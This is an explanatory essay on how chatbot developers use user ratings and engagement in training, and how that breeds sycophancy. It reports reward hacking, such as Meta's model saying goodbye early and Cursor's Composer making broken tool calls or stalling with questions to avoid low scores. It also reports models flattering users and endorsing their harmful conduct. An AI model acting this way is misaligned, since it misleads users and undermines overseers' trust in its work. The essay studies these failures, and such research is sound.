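# Why AI developers keep training chatbots on user ratings and engagement

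## How user ratings and usage figures enter a chatbot's training

Companies that run chatbots keep records of how people respond to them. ChatGPT puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, Meta AI lets people leave a heart on a message, and any chatbot service can log who comes back the next day. Developers use such records to train their models and to decide which version of a model to release. People tend to like answers that agree with them or praise them, so a model tuned for approval can start flattering users, a well-known problem that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update for this reason in April 2025, within days of releasing it. The usual explanation for why developers still use these records is commercial, and judging that explanation takes some knowledge of how the training works.

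### Post-training and reward signals

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual order of steps as instruction tuning, training a reward model, and then reinforcement learning.

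OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. Staff first fine-tune the base model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, and the training system scores the answers and adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward signal, does not include the reasons an answer scored well or badly. If answers that open with a compliment score higher, compliments become more common, whether or not anyone at the company wanted them.

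For some tasks a program can work out the score, by running a piece of code or checking a sum. For most conversation no such check exists, and no staff of human raters could keep pace with a training run. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), another textbook, writes it as a function r(x, y), which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number. The raw material is often a pile of comparisons, in which somebody looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A common way to fit the reward model is to assume that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

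P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The developer then adjusts the reward model until the probabilities implied by its scores match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If response A scores one point higher, it should be chosen about 73 per cent of the time. The score combines accuracy and charm, weighted by how much each influenced the people choosing.

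The people who judge a chatbot's responses for training have traditionally been annotators working from written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should use feedback from users instead, because annotators' judgments often differ from what users want.

### What each user signal records

A user signal is any measure of approval or use that a developer collects from the product itself. The simplest is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which records one person's verdict on one answer when they read it. It leaves out the people who did not click, the reason for the click, and whatever happened later, such as whether the advice worked. A thumbs-up is also harder to interpret than a thumbs-down, which OpenAI notes usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up may mean that the answer was right or that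 it was pleasant.

Emoji reactions are rarer still. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart, or "Love", reaction in Meta AI, which about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages receive. Hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what the paper calls AI bonding, and people often use one to end a conversation kindly. The reward model learned these patterns. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes scored appropriate refusals too low, since few people put a heart on a refusal. It also favoured farewells. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and the model that Meta trained most heavily on hearts began saying goodbye to people who had not finished talking.

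In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers to the same request and picks the one they prefer. Because the request is the same, the choice depends more on the answers and less on whether the topic is cheerful. It still can't establish which answer is true. For example, someone who asks a chatbot what a lab result means usually can't judge whether the reply is correct.

Other signals come from users' behaviour rather than their opinions. Engagement means how much people use a product, and developers measure it by number of messages, time spent or daily active users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes several engagement measures for Chai, an app of companion chatbots, which are offered as a friend, partner or character with which the user keeps up a relationship. Conversation length is the average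 number of messages a user sends in a session. The retry rate is the share of answers that users asked the chatbot to produce again. To create training labels without human labellers, the Chai team could count an answer as engaging if the user sent any reply to it.

Users may reply to a chatbot out of anger as well as interest. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested this on BlenderBot, a research chatbot from Meta. They trained classifiers on different signals and used each one to choose the best of 20 candidate answers. Choosing the answer most likely to get a reply raised the share of controversial answers from 17 to 24.5 per cent and that of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent. Choosing the answer most likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words cut controversial answers to 8.5 per cent. BlenderBot was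 a small model by today's standards, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that two signals that both seem to measure enjoyment changed the chatbot's answers in opposite directions.

Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Irvine and colleagues call it the overall measure that commercial firms often aim to improve, and also explain why it is awkward to train on. To measure a new model's thirty-day retention, a developer has to keep the same group of users on that model for thirty days. It is also hard to trace a return visit to any particular answer. People come back because the answers were good, but also out of habit or because they have grown attached. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return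 daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

### Two routes from the user to the model

A developer can either include user ratings and usage figures in the training reward, where they change the model directly, or use them to decide which finished model to release.

In Meta's experiment with hearts, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model on a reward that gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, making up none, about 9 per cent or about 23 per cent of the total. As that share rose, the versions scored better on predicted hearts and worse on helpfulness. OpenAI also combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. It says that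 the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour.

The weight given to user liking can change which answer gets the higher total score, as in this example with made-up numbers. Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a business plan, and the model produces two answers. The candid one scores 0.80 on the developer's main reward and 0.55 on user liking. The flattering one scores 0.70 and 0.75. If liking has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the candid answer totals 0.80 − 0.25w and the flattering answer totals 0.70 + 0.05w.

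| Weight on user liking | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.705 |
| 0.3 | 0.725 | 0.715 |
| 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.720 |

The totals are equal at w = 1/3. Training favours the candid answer when the weight is lower and the flattering one when it is higher, even though the answers themselves have not changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery itself.

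The tipping point depends on how firmly the main reward separates the two answers. If a is the candid answer's lead on the main reward and b the flattering answer's lead on liking, the balance tips at a / (a + b), here 0.10 / 0.30. Shrink the candid answer's lead to 0.02 and it tips at about 0.09. A weight that does no harm in arithmetic, where a wrong answer loses heavily on the main reward, may therefore be enough to tip the balance on somebody's poem or marriage, where the main reward has little to go on. (Meta's weights are not quite comparable, since each of its reward models scored a separate set of prompts.)

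The release route starts once training has finished. OpenAI's account of its procedure in May 2025 shows where user signals come in. Staff tried out many small adjustments to the training separately, combined them into one candidate model, and put the candidate through four kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
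- Conversations with in-house experts, known informally as "vibe checks", to catch what the automated tests miss.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
- A small A/B test, meaning a trial that gives different model versions to random groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

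An A/B test can change which model the public gets, even though it does not alter the models themselves. Suppose a developer has six candidates, none of them trained on any user signal. They will differ somewhat in how readily they agree with people, if only because their training data differed. If users like agreement and the developer ships the candidate with the most thumbs-up, the public will probably get one of the more agreeable ones, and the next update will build on that model's training recipe. Choosing between models this way has a much weaker effect than training with a reward, because a reward acts on a vast number of individual answers, while a launch decision is a single choice between whole models. But it can favor any trait that users respond to, including traits that nobody thought to measure.

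A reward model can replace part of the live test. Han and colleagues used theirs to score the answers of ten successive Meta models, none directly trained for hearts, and compared the scores with the change in hearts when real users tried each model. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could predict with fair confidence, before a live test, whether a candidate would receive fewer hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to screen models before release, provided that developers also check helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety separately.

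The ChatGPT update of April 2025 involved both routes. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it responded well. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) was surprised that this was apparently the first time these ratings had served as a reward, since the company had been collecting them for a couple of years. If he is right, any earlier influence of the ratings on ChatGPT came mainly through decisions about what to release. A developer could therefore remove the ratings from the reward and still favor models that users rate well when deciding what to release. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not specify which use had changed.

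### Sycophancy, warmth and politeness

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. A chatbot that agrees with a correct statement is not sycophantic, and neither is one that is kind to somebody having a bad week. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must express a belief, preference or view of themselves; the answer must move towards it; and the move must make the answer a worse guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a correction or overstating confidence, so a friendly tone alone does not count.

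Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) give an example in *FIGS*, a benchmark that scores sycophancy and empathy separately. A team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects it was deliberate, and wants help drafting a complaint. A good answer acknowledges the frustration and points out that a missed deadline does not prove intent. The chatbot is being sycophantic if it calls the delay deliberate just because the user insists "I need you to take my side", without offering new evidence. It is right to change position if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate. A chatbot that edits the draft without mentioning the frustration avoids sycophancy but shows no empathy. Pulipaka and colleagues worry that tests which treat all sympathy as suspect will push developers towards cold and dismissive models.

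Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, has used a similar working test, which Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of all conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

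Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate in practice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained for warmth also became more sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating chatbot answers, found that sycophancy expressed as excitement was associated with favourable impressions, but obsequiousness was not. So users reward only flattery that resembles friendliness, and a thumbs-up does not show whether the user was responding to honest kindness or false praise.

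### The commercial explanation

Developers know all this. In the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Ignorance therefore cannot explain why developers still use user signals. The commercial explanation rests on four premises.

1. User signals improve products cheaply. They arrive in large numbers from the people the product is for, and they reveal failures that a developer would otherwise have to pay annotators to find.
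2. Part of what the signals measure is a liking for flattery, which a developer cannot easily separate from a liking for good answers.
3. A developer that discounts the signals loses users or revenue, because its chatbot becomes less agreeable than those of its rivals.
4. Outside pressure, from courts, regulators and legislators, has not offset that loss.

The explanation needs all four premises. If flattery didn't affect the ratings, training on them would just be good practice, and there would be nothing to explain. If a developer could discount the ratings without losing customers, continuing to train on them would look more like habit or an unsolved measurement problem. The third premise is the most open to doubt because it depends on what users do over months, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records their reaction to a single answer.

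## What developers gain from user signals

Developers value user signals partly because they come with real requests. A company can write test questions and hire people to invent conversations, but neither reproduces everyday use, which includes half-finished sentences, unusual requests and conversations that last for weeks. Users supply this material for free, and some also rate the answers.

### Real requests in large numbers

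In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue for training Composer, a model that edits code inside the programming tool Cursor, on real sessions, so that developers don't have to simulate users. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Engineers can simulate a computer closely, but users are much harder to simulate, and a second model that plays the user adds errors of its own.

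Meta has measured the benefit of training on recent user prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one trial, the team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. When users tried both, the model trained on the newer prompts did 1.6 per cent better on breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and 10.6 per cent better on depth (how much they used them, if they used them at all).

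That trial varied the prompts, not the ratings. A developer could therefore keep its users' requests but have someone else judge the answers. This matters for the commercial explanation because flattery enters mainly through the judging. The conversations themselves can also skew training somewhat. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, but the chatbot's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns.

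Real traffic also exposes faults that nobody thought to test for. Meta's characters often answered in English when people wrote to them in Hindi, a fault that a benchmark of English questions would not have revealed. The reward model made this worse by scoring English answers higher. The team gathered failed conversations from live traffic, trained on them and corrected the reward model with extra comparisons. On a deliberately hard test set, the failure rate fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent.

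User signals also give developers more data. Irvine and colleagues say that having contractors rank tens of thousands of responses for each system is slow and expensive. Their company, Chai, could instead draw labels from 50 million partial conversations. The more of these labels they used, the longer people talked to the chatbot. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added only about 5.

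Hearts and thumbs are cruder labels than side-by-side choices. To test how much accuracy is lost, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the remaining answers, each labelled "good" or "bad". It was about 3 per cent less accurate than a model trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. A developer with millions of users can make up for poor labels by collecting more of them, provided that the errors are random. More data won't remove an error that users share, such as a liking for praise.

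### What live tests found at Chai and Meta

Chai published its experiments in 2023, using a model far weaker than today's, so they are mainly of historical interest, but they are still unusual in following users for a month. For each message, the chatbot produced four candidate answers, a reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. The chatbot's own settings stayed the same. Irvine and colleagues built three reward models from different user signals and gave each to a separate group of new users. Another group used the chatbot without a reward model, and the table shows the change relative to that group.

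| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10 users in 100 would have come back anyway, a 30 per cent improvement raises that to about 13. The margins of error on retention are roughly 4.5 points either way, so the second and third rows may not differ. But the reward model that produced the longest conversations did the least to bring people back. A developer who judged by conversation length would have picked the wrong model, even on purely commercial grounds.

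Chai's star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top mark, four stars, to 84 per cent of the answers they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no detectable effect on conversation length. A model trained to predict at least three stars lengthened conversations by almost 10 per cent, so avoiding bad answers apparently mattered more than seeking top marks. Engagement also depends on things besides what the chatbot writes. When the team added a one-second delay, conversations became 3 per cent shorter.

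Han and colleagues also tested their three versions of Meta's model on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the smaller weight on hearts received 9.7 per cent more of them than the baseline, and the version with the larger weight received 28 per cent more. Hearts are rare, so these gains amount to a rise from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to about 1,100 and 1,280. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller one is uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 per cent to nearly 19, and the true range is probably wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned users rather than individual prompts to each version.

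Helpfulness scores fell by 4 per cent for the milder version and 16 per cent for the stronger one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7 per cent to 2.0 and 2.8 per cent respectively, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model finds an easy way to raise its score without serving the score's purpose. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where there is often no factual standard for judging the chatbot's answers.

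Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users of Meta AI, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how heavily people used the chatbot on the first day. Still, somebody who likes a chatbot will both give it hearts and return to it, so the correlation doesn't prove that a model trained to earn more hearts will keep more users. The live test measured hearts rather than return visits, and Han and colleagues warn that the model's habit of saying goodbye may please people in the moment at the expense of longer-term use.

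### Side-by-side choices at OpenAI

The most striking reported gain comes from OpenAI, but it is also the least well documented. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had shown people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI had used a distillation of their choices to train GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

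Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. But Schechner and colleagues report that the approach significantly raised engagement, which the company tracked on dashboards of daily active users. One person who had worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff warned against overusing them. The Journal connects this reliance with the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025, and reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was again asking for "better use of user signals" that December.

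If the Journal is right, users' side-by-side choices were already shaping GPT-4o's training before OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward.

The "wow" is limited evidence because the Journal gives no figure for the rise in daily use and describes no control group. Daily use of a popular product also rises when the company adds a feature or gets into the news. Nie and colleagues, who ran controlled trials, say that the overall growth in use of Meta's characters cannot be credited entirely to better models. OpenAI's result is in the same direction as Chai's and Meta's, but its size is unknown.

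The test results may have stayed flat because users' choices taught the model a more likeable manner without making it more capable. Or those choices may have improved skills that science and reasoning tests leave out, such as judging how long an answer should be or what a user means by a vague question. Both could be true. Research on a different kind of feedback suggests a similar limit. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two collections of chat logs for feedback that users had given in passing, for instance by asking for clarification. Training on the content of that feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

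A rise in daily users is valuable to a developer whose revenue depends on the size of its audience, whether or not the chatbot has improved. It is weaker evidence that user signals make a better product, because more people may return to a chatbot that is no more accurate than before.

### Signals closer to the result

Programmers give a more telling signal than a heart when they decide whether to use a piece of suggested code. Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned acceptances and rejections into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance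 is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The training method needs programmers' responses to the current version of the model, and Cursor can release a version and collect the data for the next step within two hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers had been accepting 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. They got roughly as much help with far fewer interruptions, whereas reward schemes for chatbots rarely give any credit for not responding.

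An accepted suggestion may still be a poor one. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company first tuned its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company added a stricter measure, the number of characters that a programmer accepts and keeps. A newer model raised accepted-and-retained characters by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent. It also responded 35 per cent faster, which may account for some of the gain, since Chai found that speed alone affects how much people use a chatbot.

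Cursor trained Composer, its larger coding model, on a similar signal from users' responses. After this training, 2.28 per cent more of Composer's edits stayed in the codebase and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Delay also fell again, by about 10 per cent. These gains are small compared with Meta's 28 per cent more hearts, but they are closer to what customers pay for.

Reward hacking also occurred here. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training than in a simulation, because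 people with work to do are unforgiving, and that each trick amounts to a bug report. That holds only where users can recognise a bad result. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited anything, and had to change the reward.

A user signal is most likely to track usefulness when the user can check the answer, loses something if it is wrong, and gives the signal after finding out. A programmer can run the code, has to fix it if it fails, and signals whether it was useful by keeping or deleting it. Even this check is incomplete, because working code can have a security hole that the programmer never notices. Someone who asks whether to confront a sister about money has no comparable way to test the advice, and will usually rate it before trying it.

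Mental-health support is a hard case because a good measure of results exists but is awkward to collect. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method for automatically improving the instructions given to Ash, a support chatbot from Slingshot AI, through repeated live tests that mainly measure whether people return the next day. The developers preferred this measure to the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about symptoms of depression, because the app records return visits automatically, while surveys burden users and miss those who drop out. They also point out that Ash's heavier users improve more on the PHQ-9. But people who are getting better may be more inclined to continue, and those whom Ash doesn't help may leave, so the instructions that bring more people back the next day may not be the ones that treat them best. The developers say they also chose return visits because adoption is the immediate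 constraint, and Ash needs enough returning users before anyone can measure its clinical effect.

### Could expert raters or written principles do the job?

If hearts and thumbs mostly capture tone, a developer might do better to pay experts, or to write down what a good answer is and have a model score by that. Meta's later work gives this objection some support. For its characters, the company tried reward models based on five user signals: replying within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written comments. Nie and colleagues concluded that these were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

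- People skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model comes to favour long answers over questions.
- They often click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The paper likens the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of positive and negative ratings from others, so the reward model can score the topic instead of the answer.
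- The click may reflect the user's mood from earlier in the conversation.

A developer can increase engagement without using users' clicks as a direct reward. Meta made trained annotators' choices the main reward and used predicted replies and thumbs-up only to help select training examples. In seven-day live tests, usually with a tenth of traffic on each version, seven of the eight models released after launch raised engagement over the previous version, by Meta's own measure. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

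However, using annotators instead of users to judge replies helps with flattery only if the developer also changes what they judge. Meta still pursued engagement, asking annotators which reply was more engaging and using users' behaviour in live tests to decide whether each new version had succeeded. Across the fifteen versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent. The seventh version, built before the public launch, scored 50.5 per cent on a hard mathematics benchmark, against 68.0 for the Llama model it started from.

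Replacing user signals with expert judgement would be expensive at OpenAI's scale. If a rater needs two minutes to compare two answers properly, a million comparisons would take about 33,000 hours, or a full working day for more than 4,000 people, and ChatGPT was showing users millions of pairs a day. Developers don't need that many expert comparisons, because careful ones are more useful than hasty ones, but they do need a steady supply. Meta's reward model from September 2024 picked the preferred answer in only 50 to 51 per cent of interactive comparisons from the following three months, which is about chance level, and the company had to keep buying new batches.

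Hired raters disagree with one another too. When Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies, its reward models matched them about 71 to 73 per cent of the time where all three agreed. The models matched one annotator picked at random only about 60 per cent of the time, hardly better than before training. There may be no expert answer to which reply is more engaging.

Written principles scale far better because a model can apply them to any number of answers. GitHub has a language model score Copilot's suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. It also runs automatic tests of whether the code works and has specialists in particular programming languages review the suggestions. Good criteria can evidently please users too. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports that the Chinese platform RedNote trained its AI search on a reward combining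 several separately scored qualities, and that engagement rose in a live test.

Automated tests only catch problems that somebody has thought to test for. An early version of Copilot's training rewarded longer suggestions, and the model padded its code with comments until GitHub added a rule against it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) claims that a model acting as judge may also overlook what users notice. GitHub therefore keeps a live test as the last step and releases a model only if real programmers do measurably better with it.

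Meta's twelfth character model shows the risk of dropping live tests. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, which was unusually high. With real users, however, breadth of engagement barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored the new answers higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. The team now treats such a gap, or any score above 65 per cent, as a warning. It set the 65 per cent limit by comparing reward-model scores with what users did.

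## Why users reward answers that flatter them

The second premise of the commercial explanation is that user ratings and engagement partly measure how much users like flattery. This matters only if people like answers that do them no good, and if they err in the same direction often enough that collecting more ratings does not cancel out the error.

### What people choose when they compare answers

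The best-known early evidence dates from 2023 and concerns models several generations old. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature counted:

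P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. Each α is the weight people apparently gave that feature. This is the reward-model formula with the score split into parts a person can read. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices outside its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

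Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an agreeable answer that was otherwise equal would win at most about 56 times in 100. A reward model fitted to this slight preference would still score the agreeable answer about 0.24 points higher, and training would apply that difference in every conversation where the answers were otherwise close.

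Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above an unexplained correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher in 45 per cent of cases. Crowdworkers without internet access who compared the endorsement with the explained correction mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the false beliefs, so the test shows how easily a good argument can fool a neutral judge. Someone who already holds the belief would probably choose the correction less often.

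When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured became less common, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so human ratings cannot be the only cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, separated flattery from agreement with users who were right, which the 2023 analysis had not done. A grading model, which matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time, labelled whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable of two answers was preferred than the less agreeable one.

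| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The most common result in all three datasets was a tie. The crowdworkers' preference for agreement was much stronger when the user had a fact right than when the user was wrong about a moral question, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred answers that resisted a bad moral claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally reward flattery. They add that a dataset full of valid claims could still train a model to agree with users, and the model might then agree with invalid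 claims too.

Chatbot Arena is the dataset most like a developer's own user signals, because its voters are real users choosing what they like. Their preference for agreement was strongest where the user was wrong about how to treat somebody. It also rose with the stakes, from 7.8 points for minor matters to 16.3 for serious ones, whereas among the crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The comparison is imperfect because Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, and the more agreeable one may also write better. But the differences between datasets suggest that the bias depends on whom a developer asks and for what purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an Arena voter picks a personal favourite, while an annotator for a project about values may judge more deliberately.

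### What agreement does to someone in a quarrel

Researchers can show that users like flattery that harms them only by measuring both liking and harm in the same people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for personal conflicts. It appeared in *Science* in March 2026, following a 2025 preprint with the same title.

Researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as lying about having sent some documents. On 3,027 general requests for advice,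 the models endorsed the person's action considerably more often than human advisers, who did so 39 per cent of the time.

For the advice requests and the harmful statements, Cheng and colleagues based those rates only on answers that explicitly took a side, which for the median model meant 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern. For the Reddit posts, the models had to reply with only a verdict and could not say that both people had a point. The forum's verdict is the opinion of one online community, although crowdworkers' judgements gave similar results.

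Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In the first two, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels where the Reddit forum had ruled against the writer, and read a reply that sided with either them or the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table shows how much the agreeable reply changed responses on seven-point scales.

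| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone of reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply credited to a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received the agreeable one.

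People still preferred the agreeable reply. They rated its quality 9 to 15 per cent higher and, in the live chat, said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. They also had more trust in its competence and honesty. A friendly tone did not affect how right people thought they were, so a developer could not remove the effect by making the chatbot sound more neutral. Participants often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair".

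The experiments probably overstate how much people prefer flattery to good advice. Participants got either approval or disapproval, and preferring approval is not quite the same as preferring flattery to honesty. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody established who had been right. Some participants presumably had behaved well, and for them the agreeable chatbot gave the better answer. The researchers also measured participants' stated intentions after one conversation, which may differ from whether they later apologised or used the chatbot again.

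Other experiments have included an ordinary chatbot for comparison. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three on political topics. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One of the four groups used the chatbot without special instructions, and another used a version told to validate and affirm. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and newer models including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The third experiment separated emotional validation from a one-sided choice of facts. Validation accounted for people's enjoyment, while the one-sided facts made their opinions more extreme. A thumbs-up would therefore reflect how much users enjoyed the validation but not how the facts affected their opinions.

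### Why users do not correct for flattery

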